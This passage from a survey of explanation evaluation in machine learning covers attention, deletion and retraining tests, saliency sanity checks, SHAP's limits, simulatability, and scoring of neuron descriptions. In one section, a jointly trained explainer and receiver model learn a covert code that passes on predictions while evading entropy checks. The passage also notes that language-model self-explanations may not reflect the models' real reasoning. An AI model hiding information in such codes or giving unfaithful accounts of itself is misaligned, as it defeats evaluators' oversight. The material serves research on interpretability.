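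Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested the first claim by comparing the weights with gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in each word, and with the effect of deleting each word. They used Kendall's $\tau$, a correlation between rankings that is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when the rankings are identical. The average correlation with gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47 for the recurrent models, depending on the dataset and the class, and between 0.48 and 0.84 for simpler models that process each word separately. They suspect the correlation is lower for recurrent models because these mix information between words, so the weight on a word is partly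 a weight on its neighbors.

Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention changes the prediction by replacing the attention weights and keeping the rest of the model fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights concentrated on "waste". They found another set that concentrated on "was" and left the model's output at 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. They also found very different weights for many other texts, with the output allowed to change by at most 0.01 in the classification tasks. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records. When the model predicted diabetes, changing its attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words are such strong evidence.

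Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the replacement experiment. A trained part of the model computes the weights, and Jain and Wallace had bypassed it by choosing new weights separately for each text. These weights would give the same output, but Jain and Wallace had not found a model that would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. The average film review in the data has 179 words or word-pieces, which the model combines into a single number, so it is unsurprising that many combinations give the same result.

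Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to copy the original's predictions while using different attention. This worked, but the weights could not move as far as in the earlier experiment without affecting the predictions. They also gave the attention weights to a simpler classifier that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews, its $F_1$ score, which here measures how well it finds positive reviews, was 0.863 with equal weights on every word, 0.905 with the original model's weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The pattern was similar on two of the other three datasets. Because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", they dropped two news datasets as test cases after a model forced to give every word equal weight did almost as well on them as the normal one.

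Jacovi and Goldberg attribute the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace relied on the prediction assumption because they looked for different explanations of nearly the same decision on one text. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the model assumption and so required a whole alternative model. The two groups also want different things from an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants plausible or faithful explanations. They agree that their own results should worry anyone who expects attention to provide "one true, faithful interpretation".

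The experiment with the simpler classifier shows that attention weights are far from arbitrary, because they pick out words that are useful to a different model. Their usefulness to that model is mainly a fact about the texts, so it is weak evidence that the original model called the review negative because of "waste".

### Deleting the important words

Most automatic tests of faithfulness rely on deletion. If an explanation marks the words that the model relied on, deleting them should hurt the prediction, and keeping only them should preserve it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets for testing rationales, turned this into two scores. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the task model gives to its predicted class for input $x$, and let $r$ be the words in the rationale. Then

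$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input without the rationale. Suppose the task model is 0.90 confident that a film review is positive. Its confidence drops to 0.35 without the marked words, and it is 0.84 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. Despite its name, a low sufficiency score is good, because it means that the marked words were nearly enough by themselves. This rationale does well on both scores.

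An attribution has no fixed set of marked words, so DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. On film reviews, with one task model throughout, they got the following scores:

| Method | Agreement with words people marked | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
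| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people, and LIME did best on both measures of faithfulness. LIME also had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. These results support the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. However, the comparison probably favors LIME, because LIME builds its explanations by deleting words, much as the test does.

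The scores have other weaknesses. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", the model may stay confident when only one of them is removed. A rationale that marks just one will then get a comprehensiveness near zero, even if the model used both. Versions of the scores also differ. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, record only whether the predicted class changes, and in their version a high sufficiency is good. In the worked example, with two classes, the prediction flips at 0.35 and survives at 0.84, so the rationale gets 1 on both of their scores. They compared explanations made of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. Single words did best on comprehensiveness and pairs of phrases did best on sufficiency, so the type that looks best depends on which score a researcher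 reports.

### Retraining after deletion

The more basic objection is that deletion creates inputs unlike any in the model's training data, such as a review with half its words missing or a photograph covered in gray dots. The model's confidence may then fall because the input is strange, not because evidence was removed.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their classifier labeled 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original classifier could not use it.

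Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For each attribution method, they rank the pixels of every image and replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average color value, in both the training and test images. They then train five classifiers from scratch at each level and measure their accuracy. A better method removes more of the useful pixels, so accuracy should fall faster. They first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 carried information. When they deleted features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones, an ordinary deletion test still showed accuracy falling quickly, as if the order were a good one. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they began deleting the useful features.

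The results on photographs were bad for popular methods. Hooker and colleagues tested three basic ones:

- the plain gradient
- Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one
- Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network

None of these methods beat a random ranking of pixels. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better, but a third, the original SmoothGrad, did worse than a single estimate. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar split on a dataset of small images. When pixels were removed according to the rankings from Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and a version of SHAP, accuracy did not drop until 70% of them were gone, whereas several other methods found pixels that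 mattered.

Retraining fixes the problem of strange inputs, but the retrained classifier is not the one that the explanation was about. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that when accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. When accuracy doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret, since the original model may have relied on pixels whose information is also available elsewhere in the image. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on image explanations, treats ROAR as a measure of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset, and less as a test of one particular model. ROAR is therefore good at exposing attributions that miss useful pixels, but it cannot show which pixels a given classifier used for a given photograph.

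### Randomizing the model

Another test changes the classifier and involves no deletion. If a saliency map depends on what a classifier has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. After each layer, they redrew the map and compared it with the original. They also trained classifiers on images with shuffled labels. These classifiers can memorize the training images but learn nothing about what the labels mean, so their maps should differ from those of a classifier trained on the correct labels.

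Gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, a method that uses the network's last image-processing layer. Guided Backpropagation and a method that combines it with GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues found that these maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. Such maps look convincing because they trace the object the viewer sees.

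The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how they measured the change. When they kept positive and negative scores apart, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. But the shape of a bird was still visible in the map after they had randomized much of the network, and someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken it for a real explanation.

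*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that whether a method passes the sanity checks depends on the data. In its experiments, images contained more than one object and the classifier had to label just one, so a good map should highlight that object and ignore the rest. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. Guided Backpropagation may have failed on ordinary photographs partly because a photograph usually has one prominent object, which nearly any map will highlight.

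Passing the randomization tests is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change when the weights change and still be wrong. Plain gradients pass these tests but did no better than chance in the retraining experiments.

### Disagreement and the axioms of SHAP

Attribution methods often disagree, so it matters which one a developer uses. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* developed measures of disagreement from interviews with data scientists and called for evaluation measures that could identify the reliable explanation when two conflict. Without such evaluation measures, a developer who gets two different rankings of the same features has little basis for choosing between them.

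One response, proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train the task model itself so that explanation methods agree about it. Developers can adjust the amount of agreement. This may make the explanations easier to present, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement is not evidence of faithfulness.

Another response is to decide in advance what properties an attribution should have and use a method whose attributions always have them. This guarantee is the main appeal of SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. It treats the features as the people, adds them one at a time in every possible order, records how much each one changes the model's expected output, and averages those changes over all the orders.

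Suppose an invented model estimates the risk of default from two features, card balance and time in a job. The average risk across all applicants is 0.30, and one applicant's risk is 0.70. The expected risk is 0.50 given only her balance and 0.40 given only her time in the job. Her balance adds 0.20 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.25. Her time in the job adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.20 when it comes second, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.40, the difference between her risk and the average.

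That last property is called completeness. In the notation of Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, an attribution $\Phi$ is complete if

$$\sum_{j} \Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X)$$

Here $\mu$ is the baseline, the set of cases the method compares $x$ with, such as the training data. A second property is linearity. If the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature should get the same attribution as it would if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and many people consider them more reliable for this reason.

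### What complete and linear attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these properties do not help answer the questions people usually ask. An applicant may want to know whether a higher balance would raise or lower her estimated risk. A doctor may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Both questions are about how the output would change if one feature moved within some range around its current value.

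The theorem treats such a question as a choice between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature and that it falls. Someone sees only the attribution and has to decide whether to reject the first hypothesis. Specificity is the probability that they correctly keep it when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that they correctly reject it when the other one is true. Each is the figure for the least favorable model. For every complete and linear method, and for every way of reading its scores,

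$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss does equally well, with 0.5 for both.

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature, where completeness fixes the attribution as the output at $x$ minus the average output over the baseline. If the output is 0.70 and the average is 0.30, the attribution is 0.40, whether the curve is rising or falling at $x$. One can draw a rising curve and a falling curve through the same point, then adjust them away from that point until their averages match, so both get the same attribution. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because the proof can use models in which only one feature has any effect. A positive SHAP value therefore does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a value of zero does not imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer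 trials that took a value of zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect.

The theorem has two conditions. The baseline must include at least one case, such as a training example, outside the range the question is about. The family of possible models must also be flexible enough to contain the curves the proof needs. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition because they can represent any function made of straight pieces.

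The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose attributions do reveal how they behave. A plain gradient can also reliably detect whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot guarantee. The theorem concerns the worst case, and ordinary training might rarely produce the awkward models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method worked on the images. The experiments covered only two kinds of question, each about a single feature or pixel, so they do not show that SHAP is useless for other questions.

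The theorem doesn't make SHAP values false either. The applicant's balance does account for 0.25 of the gap between her prediction and the average, given the way SHAP divides it, but it is a mistake to read that figure as an answer to a different question.

The theorem also doesn't rule out testing the model directly, by changing the feature and running the model again. For a watermark of ten pixels, and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That is practical for many models, although the number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

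### The measures in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept adding measures without agreeing on which to use. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations without human participants, sorted their measures into 41 groups, and found no standard procedure. They also describe a problem with inspecting explanations by eye. When a heatmap highlights the wrong part of an image, either the explanation is faulty or the model really did rely on that part, and a reader can't tell which from the heatmap alone. A sensible heatmap can also mislead, because a faulty explanation can make a bad model look good.

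Using more measures does not settle which explanation method is more faithful, because two measures of faithfulness can rank the same methods in opposite orders. In the film-review scores above, gradients did better than attention on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129) but worse on sufficiency (0.112 against 0.097, where lower is better). Practice also varies. Among the 34 researchers and practitioners in the 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 70.6% had used attributions, and they named 16 different techniques. To check their explanations, 44.1% compared them with expert knowledge, 38.2% ran sanity checks and 35.3% used quantitative measures. By Jacovi and Goldberg's rules, the most common check, comparison with expert knowledge, measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

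Moshkovitz and colleagues ask only that an explanation be verifiably consistent with the model or with the specific behavior it claims to describe. The explanation must therefore make a claim that could turn out to be false. "Your balance was the most important factor" is too vague to check until someone specifies a baseline and a meaning of "important". A counterfactual explanation meets this standard, because one run of the model can confirm or refute it.

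## What does it mean for a user to reproduce a model's prediction from an explanation?

Another way to check an explanation is to use it to predict the task model's output, then run the model and compare. Simulatability is how well a person or program, called the simulator, can make such predictions. Researchers apply the word both to models, for how easy they are to predict, and to explanations, for whether they make a model easier to predict.

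### Running a model by hand

For Lipton, simulatability is a property of the model. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. He admitted that "reasonable" is subjective. He also noticed that a model can be too big to take in as a whole even when a person can quickly work out any one prediction. In a decision tree, each input follows a single path through a series of yes-or-no questions, so a person may need only a dozen questions to work out a prediction, even if the tree has thousands of branches.

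In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) took this definition literally and had 1,000 people compute the outputs of small models themselves. The models were a decision tree, a logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum into a probability) and a tiny neural network, all trained on made-up data with two to five input numbers. For the regression and the network, a worksheet guided participants through the arithmetic. Participants then had to say what the model would output if one input number changed slightly, without blanks for redoing the calculation. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would give 50%.

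Slack and colleagues analyzed the 930 participants who passed an attention check and said they had tried. On the original input, 77% of them correctly reproduced the tree's prediction, 64% the logistic regression's and 60% the network's. On the changed input, the figures were 77%, 62% and 54%, and the last is statistically no better than guessing. Some people needed more than half an hour for the network. Slack and colleagues treat the tasks as a minimum, so a model that people cannot run by hand should not count as interpretable. They also think the tasks are useful in practice, for example to a defense attorney who wants to check a client's risk score and argue about how small changes would affect it. But passing is weak evidence of understanding, because someone can fill in a worksheet correctly without knowing what the numbers mean.

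### Two tasks for judging explanations

Nobody can step through a network with billions of parameters, so Lipton's requirement excludes most current models. Doshi-Velez and Kim turned the idea into two tasks for judging explanations. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and says what must change in the input for the model to give a different output. They wanted the results to depend only on the quality of the explanation, so that researchers could use the same task to compare a post hoc explanation with a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation.

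Forward simulation is trivial for many explanations because they contain the model's prediction. Hase and Bansal (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that a LIME explanation comes with a predicted probability, so the reader only has to copy it. This is a simple case of label leakage, where an explanation reveals the output without showing why the model produced it.

Counterfactual simulation avoids the simplest version of this problem because the person already knows the original output. However, researchers gradually changed the question. The imagined model from the first section classifies the film review "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" as positive. Doshi-Velez and Kim would ask what must change to make the output negative, and one correct answer is to replace "best" with "worst" and "unpredictable" with "predictable". *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability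 of Explanation* (2019), which used stories about aliens' preferences, supplied the change and asked only whether the output would be different. For the film review, the question would be whether replacing "best" with "worst" changes the output, which it doesn't. Hase and Bansal showed people an edited input and asked them to predict the model's output. With two possible outputs, this is the same as asking whether the output changes, but with more than two it is harder.

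Hase and Bansal say they changed the task because predicting outputs is "more scalable than soliciting creative responses". They believed they were the first to measure counterfactual simulatability for machine learning models. But Slack and colleagues had already asked people for the output on a changed input, although their participants worked from their own earlier calculations rather than from a separate explanation.

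The new question is easier to score because each item has one right answer, whereas many different edits could flip an output. But it also tests something different, since someone may correctly predict that the "worst" version stays positive without knowing what would make it negative. A refused loan applicant usually wants an answer to the original question, because she has to find a change that works herself. Results on the newer task also depend on which edits the researcher chooses.

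*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the usual form of the test today. Let $x$ be the original input, $y$ the task model's output for it, $e$ the explanation and $x'$ the changed input. The simulator $P$ predicts the output for $x'$ twice, without the explanation and then with it:

$$\hat{y}'_1 = P(x, y, x'), \qquad \hat{y}'_2 = P(x, y, e, x')$$

The simulation gain is a simulator's accuracy with explanations minus the accuracy without them. If a simulator correctly predicts the model's output for 60 of 100 changed inputs without explanations and 72 with them, the gain is 12 percentage points. Some recent work on language models uses a rescaled version of this difference, called normalized simulatability gain.

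### Explanation as communication

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, made the idea of reproducing a prediction more general by treating explanation as communication between two parties, either of which can be a person or a machine. Their setup has three parts:

- The classifier $C$ is the task model. It reads an input $x$ and outputs a prediction $C(x)$.
- The explainer $E$ sees the input and the prediction, and sometimes the classifier's internal numbers. It sends a message, which in these experiments is a handful of words from the input, in no particular order.
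- The layperson $L$ receives the message and tries to recover the classifier's prediction from it.

In Treviso and Martins's setup, a layperson tries to reproduce the model's prediction from the explanation without seeing the whole input, which the simulator in Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation does see. When the layperson is a machine, Treviso and Martins use a simple linear model, because a more powerful one might reproduce the predictions well even from bad explanations.

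The idea comes from the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in *Convention* (1969). In such a game, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and both win if the receiver responds correctly to the sender's signal. Lewis's best-known example is the arrangement between Paul Revere and the sexton of a Boston church, who was to hang one lantern if the British came by land and two if they came by sea. The code worked because the two men had agreed on it, and the opposite code would have worked equally well.

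The communication success rate, or CSR, is the share of cases in which the layperson recovers the classifier's prediction. For $N$ inputs,

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[\,C(x_n) = L(E(x_n, C(x_n)))\,\big]$$

where the square brackets equal 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. Here is a made-up example with ten film reviews:

| Reviews | True label | Classifier | Layperson | Match? |
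|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | positive | positive | positive | yes |
| 4 | positive | positive | negative | no |
| 5 | positive | negative | negative | yes |
| 6, 7, 8 | negative | negative | negative | yes |
| 9 | negative | negative | positive | no |
| 10 | negative | positive | positive | yes |

The layperson matches the classifier on eight of the ten reviews, so the CSR is 8/10, or 80%. Two of those matches count as successes even though the classifier got the reviews wrong. The layperson gives the true label for only six of the ten reviews.

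### Results with a machine layperson

Treviso and Martins tested this on five datasets. SST contains single sentences from film reviews, IMDB contains whole film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews with one to five stars. From AG News, they used only the world and business articles. Each item in SNLI pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the classifier decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, the message contains words from the premise, and the layperson also sees the full hypothesis.

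The main classifier was a recurrent network with attention, much like the ones in the dispute over whether attention explains predictions. The simplest explainer picked words at random. The others picked the words with the highest attention weights, the words with the largest gradient scores, or the words found by erasure, which repeatedly removes the most attended word and runs the classifier again. Messages had 4 words for SNLI, 5 for SST and 10 for the rest. The success rates, in percent, were:

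| Explainer | SST | IMDB | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 69.4 | 67.3 | 92.4 | 58.3 | 75.8 |
| Gradient | 79.4 | 86.3 | 96.5 | 70.5 | 76.7 |
| Erasure | 80.1 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 78.7 | 77.9 |
| Attention | 84.2 | 93.1 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 78.7 |

On every dataset, attention did best and erasure beat gradients, though sometimes by less than a point. Treviso and Martins suggest that the words with the largest local effect on the output are not necessarily the most informative. The gap between attention and gradients was largest in an extra English-to-German translation experiment, where the layperson had to guess the next German word. It guessed 22.0% correctly from the translation so far, 35.2% with one English word chosen by gradient, and 62.6% with one chosen by attention. This version of erasure uses attention to decide which words to remove, so its results are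 not independent support for attention. On IMDB, its messages shared an average of 85% of their words with the attention messages.

The row for random words shows that a success rate can be misleading by itself. A rate of 97.6% on AG News is only 5.2 points above the 92.4% reached with ten random words. Ten words are about a quarter of an average 38-word article, which is usually enough to reveal whether the subject is business. On SNLI, the layperson reaches about 74% from the hypothesis alone, with no message, so the four words chosen by attention add less than five points.

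On IMDB and SNLI, the layperson reproduced the classifier's prediction more often as the explainer sent more words, but less often when it sent too many. Treviso and Martins expected this because an explainer that forwards the whole review selects nothing, so its message gives no information about how the classifier behaves. The layperson is then a weak classifier trying to imitate a stronger one.

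Treviso and Martins also tried classifiers with sparse attention, which gives most words a weight of exactly zero, so the explainer can send every word with a nonzero weight. This worked about as well as sending a fixed number of words. They argue that such messages are more faithful because the mechanism that picks the words is also used to make the prediction. The success rate cannot establish this, because it only shows that the chosen words are useful to another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with a simpler classifier has the same limitation.

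### Private codes and human readers

Treviso and Martins then trained an explainer and a layperson together, so that the explainer would learn to send whatever messages worked best. Training minimized

$$\lambda\,\lVert \tilde{h} - h \rVert^2 \;-\; \log p(\hat{y} \mid m)$$

where $m$ is the message, $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's prediction and $p$ is the probability that the layperson gives to that prediction. The second term rewards successful communication. In the first term, $h$ is a summary of the classifier's internal state and $\tilde{h}$ is the explainer's estimate of it, so this term pushes the explainer to follow the classifier's own processing. They set $\lambda$ to 1.

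The two programs could develop a code, like the one Revere and the sexton agreed on. An explainer with access to the prediction could send "film" whenever it is positive and "plot" whenever it is negative. The layperson would soon learn the code, and the success rate would approach 100% even though the messages would not explain the predictions.

Treviso and Martins took two precautions to keep the explainer from passing on the prediction in code. They banned 127 very common words, such as "the", from messages. They also hid the classifier's prediction from the explainer most of the time, gradually changing the probability that it saw the prediction until it reached 20% at the end of training. To choose that figure, they measured the entropy of the messages, which is low when the same few words keep coming up. On IMDB, an explainer that always saw the prediction reached 99.9% success with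 an entropy of 3.72, compared with 9.38 for ordinary attention messages, which suggests it was using a few words as a code. At 20%, success was 98.5% and entropy 6.05. They accepted this as a compromise and concluded that the success rate does not capture the quality of an explanation.

The real test was whether people could read the messages. Two annotators for IMDB and two for SNLI saw the words from 200 documents as a shuffled word cloud, with the full hypothesis for SNLI, and guessed the label. The table gives success rates in percent for people and for the machine layperson on the same documents:

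| Explainer | IMDB, people | IMDB, machine | SNLI, people | SNLI, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 73.5 | 84.5 | 65.75 | 72.5 |
| Erasure | 89.25 | 94.0 | 72.5 | 73.5 |
| Attention | 89.25 | 93.0 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| Trained with the layperson | 96.75 | 98.5 | 58.0 | 93.5 |

On IMDB, people recovered the model's predictions more often from the jointly trained explainer's messages than from any other method's, though the messages averaged only 2.7 words. They included "great excellent" for a positive review and "bland badly something" for a negative one. On SNLI, its messages were about as short, but people recovered only 58% of the predictions from them, while its machine partner recovered 93.5%. The annotators said they were unsure in 65% of these cases, compared with 25% for attention.

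The machine layperson had trained on many thousands of the explainer's messages, so it could learn any regular pattern in them. The human annotators had only the ordinary meanings of the words. Those meanings were enough on IMDB, because words like "excellent" indicate a positive review. In SNLI, a few words from the premise don't reliably indicate "implies" or "contradicts".

The precautions seem to have failed on SNLI. When Treviso and Martins let the explainer see the prediction 20% of the time instead of never, the machine's success on validation data rose from 80.7% to 93.4%. Much of the improvement probably came from the explainer passing on the answer. The entropy check did not reveal a problem, since the messages had an entropy of 9.81, against 9.76 for ordinary attention. Evidently, a code can use many different words. Treviso and Martins draw the milder conclusion that SNLI needs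 more sophisticated explainers.

The IMDB result also has a weakness, because the annotators had to guess the document's label and the classifier got about 92% of IMDB labels right. An annotator who sees "great excellent" and concludes that the reviewer liked the film will usually match the classifier without thinking about the classifier.

### Plausible, faithful or useful?

Researchers who run tests like these disagree about what the tests measure. Treviso and Martins use communication success as a criterion of plausibility because they assume that explaining means conveying the reason for a decision in terms a person can understand. That criterion fits their human results but not their machine results, since a program's success at decoding messages people can't read is no evidence that anyone would find them convincing. Communication success can also differ from plausibility as other researchers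 measure it. If a convincing explanation points to the wrong output, people will rate it highly and then predict incorrectly.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls simulatability "a special case of faithfulness". A common way to measure faithfulness is to test whether a program can learn to predict the task model's outputs from its explanations. Simulatability is the same measurement with a human in place of the program. An explanation can therefore be faithful without being simulatable. For example, a printout of the model's weights is perfectly faithful on this definition, because the weights reproduce every output, but no human could predict anything from it.

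This reading assumes that two models with the same outputs reason in the same way, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. It is consistent with their warnings against testing faithfulness by what people think of an explanation or how well they make decisions with it, because a user's prediction is right only if it matches the model's output.

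But the reader's prediction still depends partly on the reader's own knowledge. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a language model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks. A reader who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect the model to answer "yes" to "Can pigs use chopsticks?". If the model has wrongly learned that pigs are not omnivores, it will answer "no", and the reader's prediction will be wrong even though the answer is consistent with the explanation. Chen and colleagues accept such errors because checking what the model has learned for every question would take too long. So a wrong prediction doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful. Rudin's example of an imitation that relies on race showed that readers can also predict correctly from an unfaithful explanation.

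Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, repeat the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness, but they use it to measure usefulness. Citing evidence that language models' self-explanations may not reflect how the models reach their answers, they ask whether the explanations still help people predict the models. An explanation can be useful in this sense without being true to the model's reasoning, but they have to assume that users benefit from predicting outputs and that the test questions resemble the ones users will face. They address the second assumption by comparing several ways of changing a question, because an apparent benefit could otherwise be an artifact of how the researcher built the test. Measuring usefulness also requires a comparison without the explanation, since a simulator may predict well from the question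 alone.

Usefulness is the easiest of these readings to defend because it goes least beyond what the experiment measures. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* uses an even narrower description, calling an explanation that improves predictions "useful for simulation". This doesn't establish whether the explanation is useful for anything else. The faithfulness reading needs extra evidence about how the model works, and the plausibility reading needs human recipients.

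### Scoring descriptions of neurons

Researchers also use prediction to test descriptions of a model's parts. A neuron in a language model produces a number, called its activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads. A description such as "responds to the names of cities" covers the neuron's behavior on all texts, so it doesn't explain any single output of the model. But if the description is accurate, a reader should be able to predict from it when the neuron will be active.

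At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated this test with GPT-4. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes their procedure:

1. GPT-4 reads five excerpts of 64 tokens on which the neuron was most active, with the activations converted to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and writes a description.
2. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
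3. A program computes the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the description's score.

With $a_t$ for the actual activation on token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ for the predicted one and bars for averages, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activation, and a score of 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

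Bills and colleagues ran this method on all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, and just over 1,000 descriptions (about 0.33%) scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. It also noted that the descriptions cover only the text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's effect on the model's output. Even a high-scoring description could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it only captures a correlation.

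The method spread anyway, and a 2025 survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, calls it the most widespread automated way to evaluate descriptions. The survey also mentions a newer variant that tests whether descriptions help a simulator predict the whole model's output, which is closer to what Doshi-Velez and Kim meant by simulatability. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) brings many existing scores into one framework, in which a description is good if the presence or absence of the concept predicts whether the neuron is active. *DUNE* (2026) does the same for image models, using images that were not used to choose the description. The disagreement over names has spread too, since *NeuronScope* (2026) presents the correlation score as a measure of faithfulness.

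Much of this work now describes features instead of neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They also use simpler tasks than predicting every activation. In detection, a language model uses a description to predict whether a feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, it decides whether marked tokens in the excerpt fit the description. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which is typical of current practice, two language models, Qwen and Mistral, each write one-sentence descriptions of features and use the other's descriptions to predict when the features will be active.

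Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on how much these scores reveal. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that choices about how to run the test affected the scores more than the type of autoencoder did. For activation predictions on one small model, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. Average scores looked stable, but the ten best-described features in one random sample overlapped with the ten best in another little more than they would by chance. Detection was the most stable measure overall. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, and its scores changed even when only the wording of the descriptions did.

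Xupeng Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, showed that a program can get high fuzzing scores without any description. In a public collection of tests on GPT-2, excerpts had an average of 3.6 marked tokens when the feature was inactive and 1.9 when it was active. A rule that only counts the marked tokens, and is given the number in the inactive excerpts, reached an accuracy of 0.969, averaged over the two kinds of excerpt, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

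Chen's evidence suggests that descriptions have some value. Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and did not show that published rankings of features are wrong. In a test without these clues, one model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it read the right descriptions, and 0.013 when it read shuffled ones. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score that a rule can reach without using the description.

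## Can a user reproduce the predictions without understanding the model?

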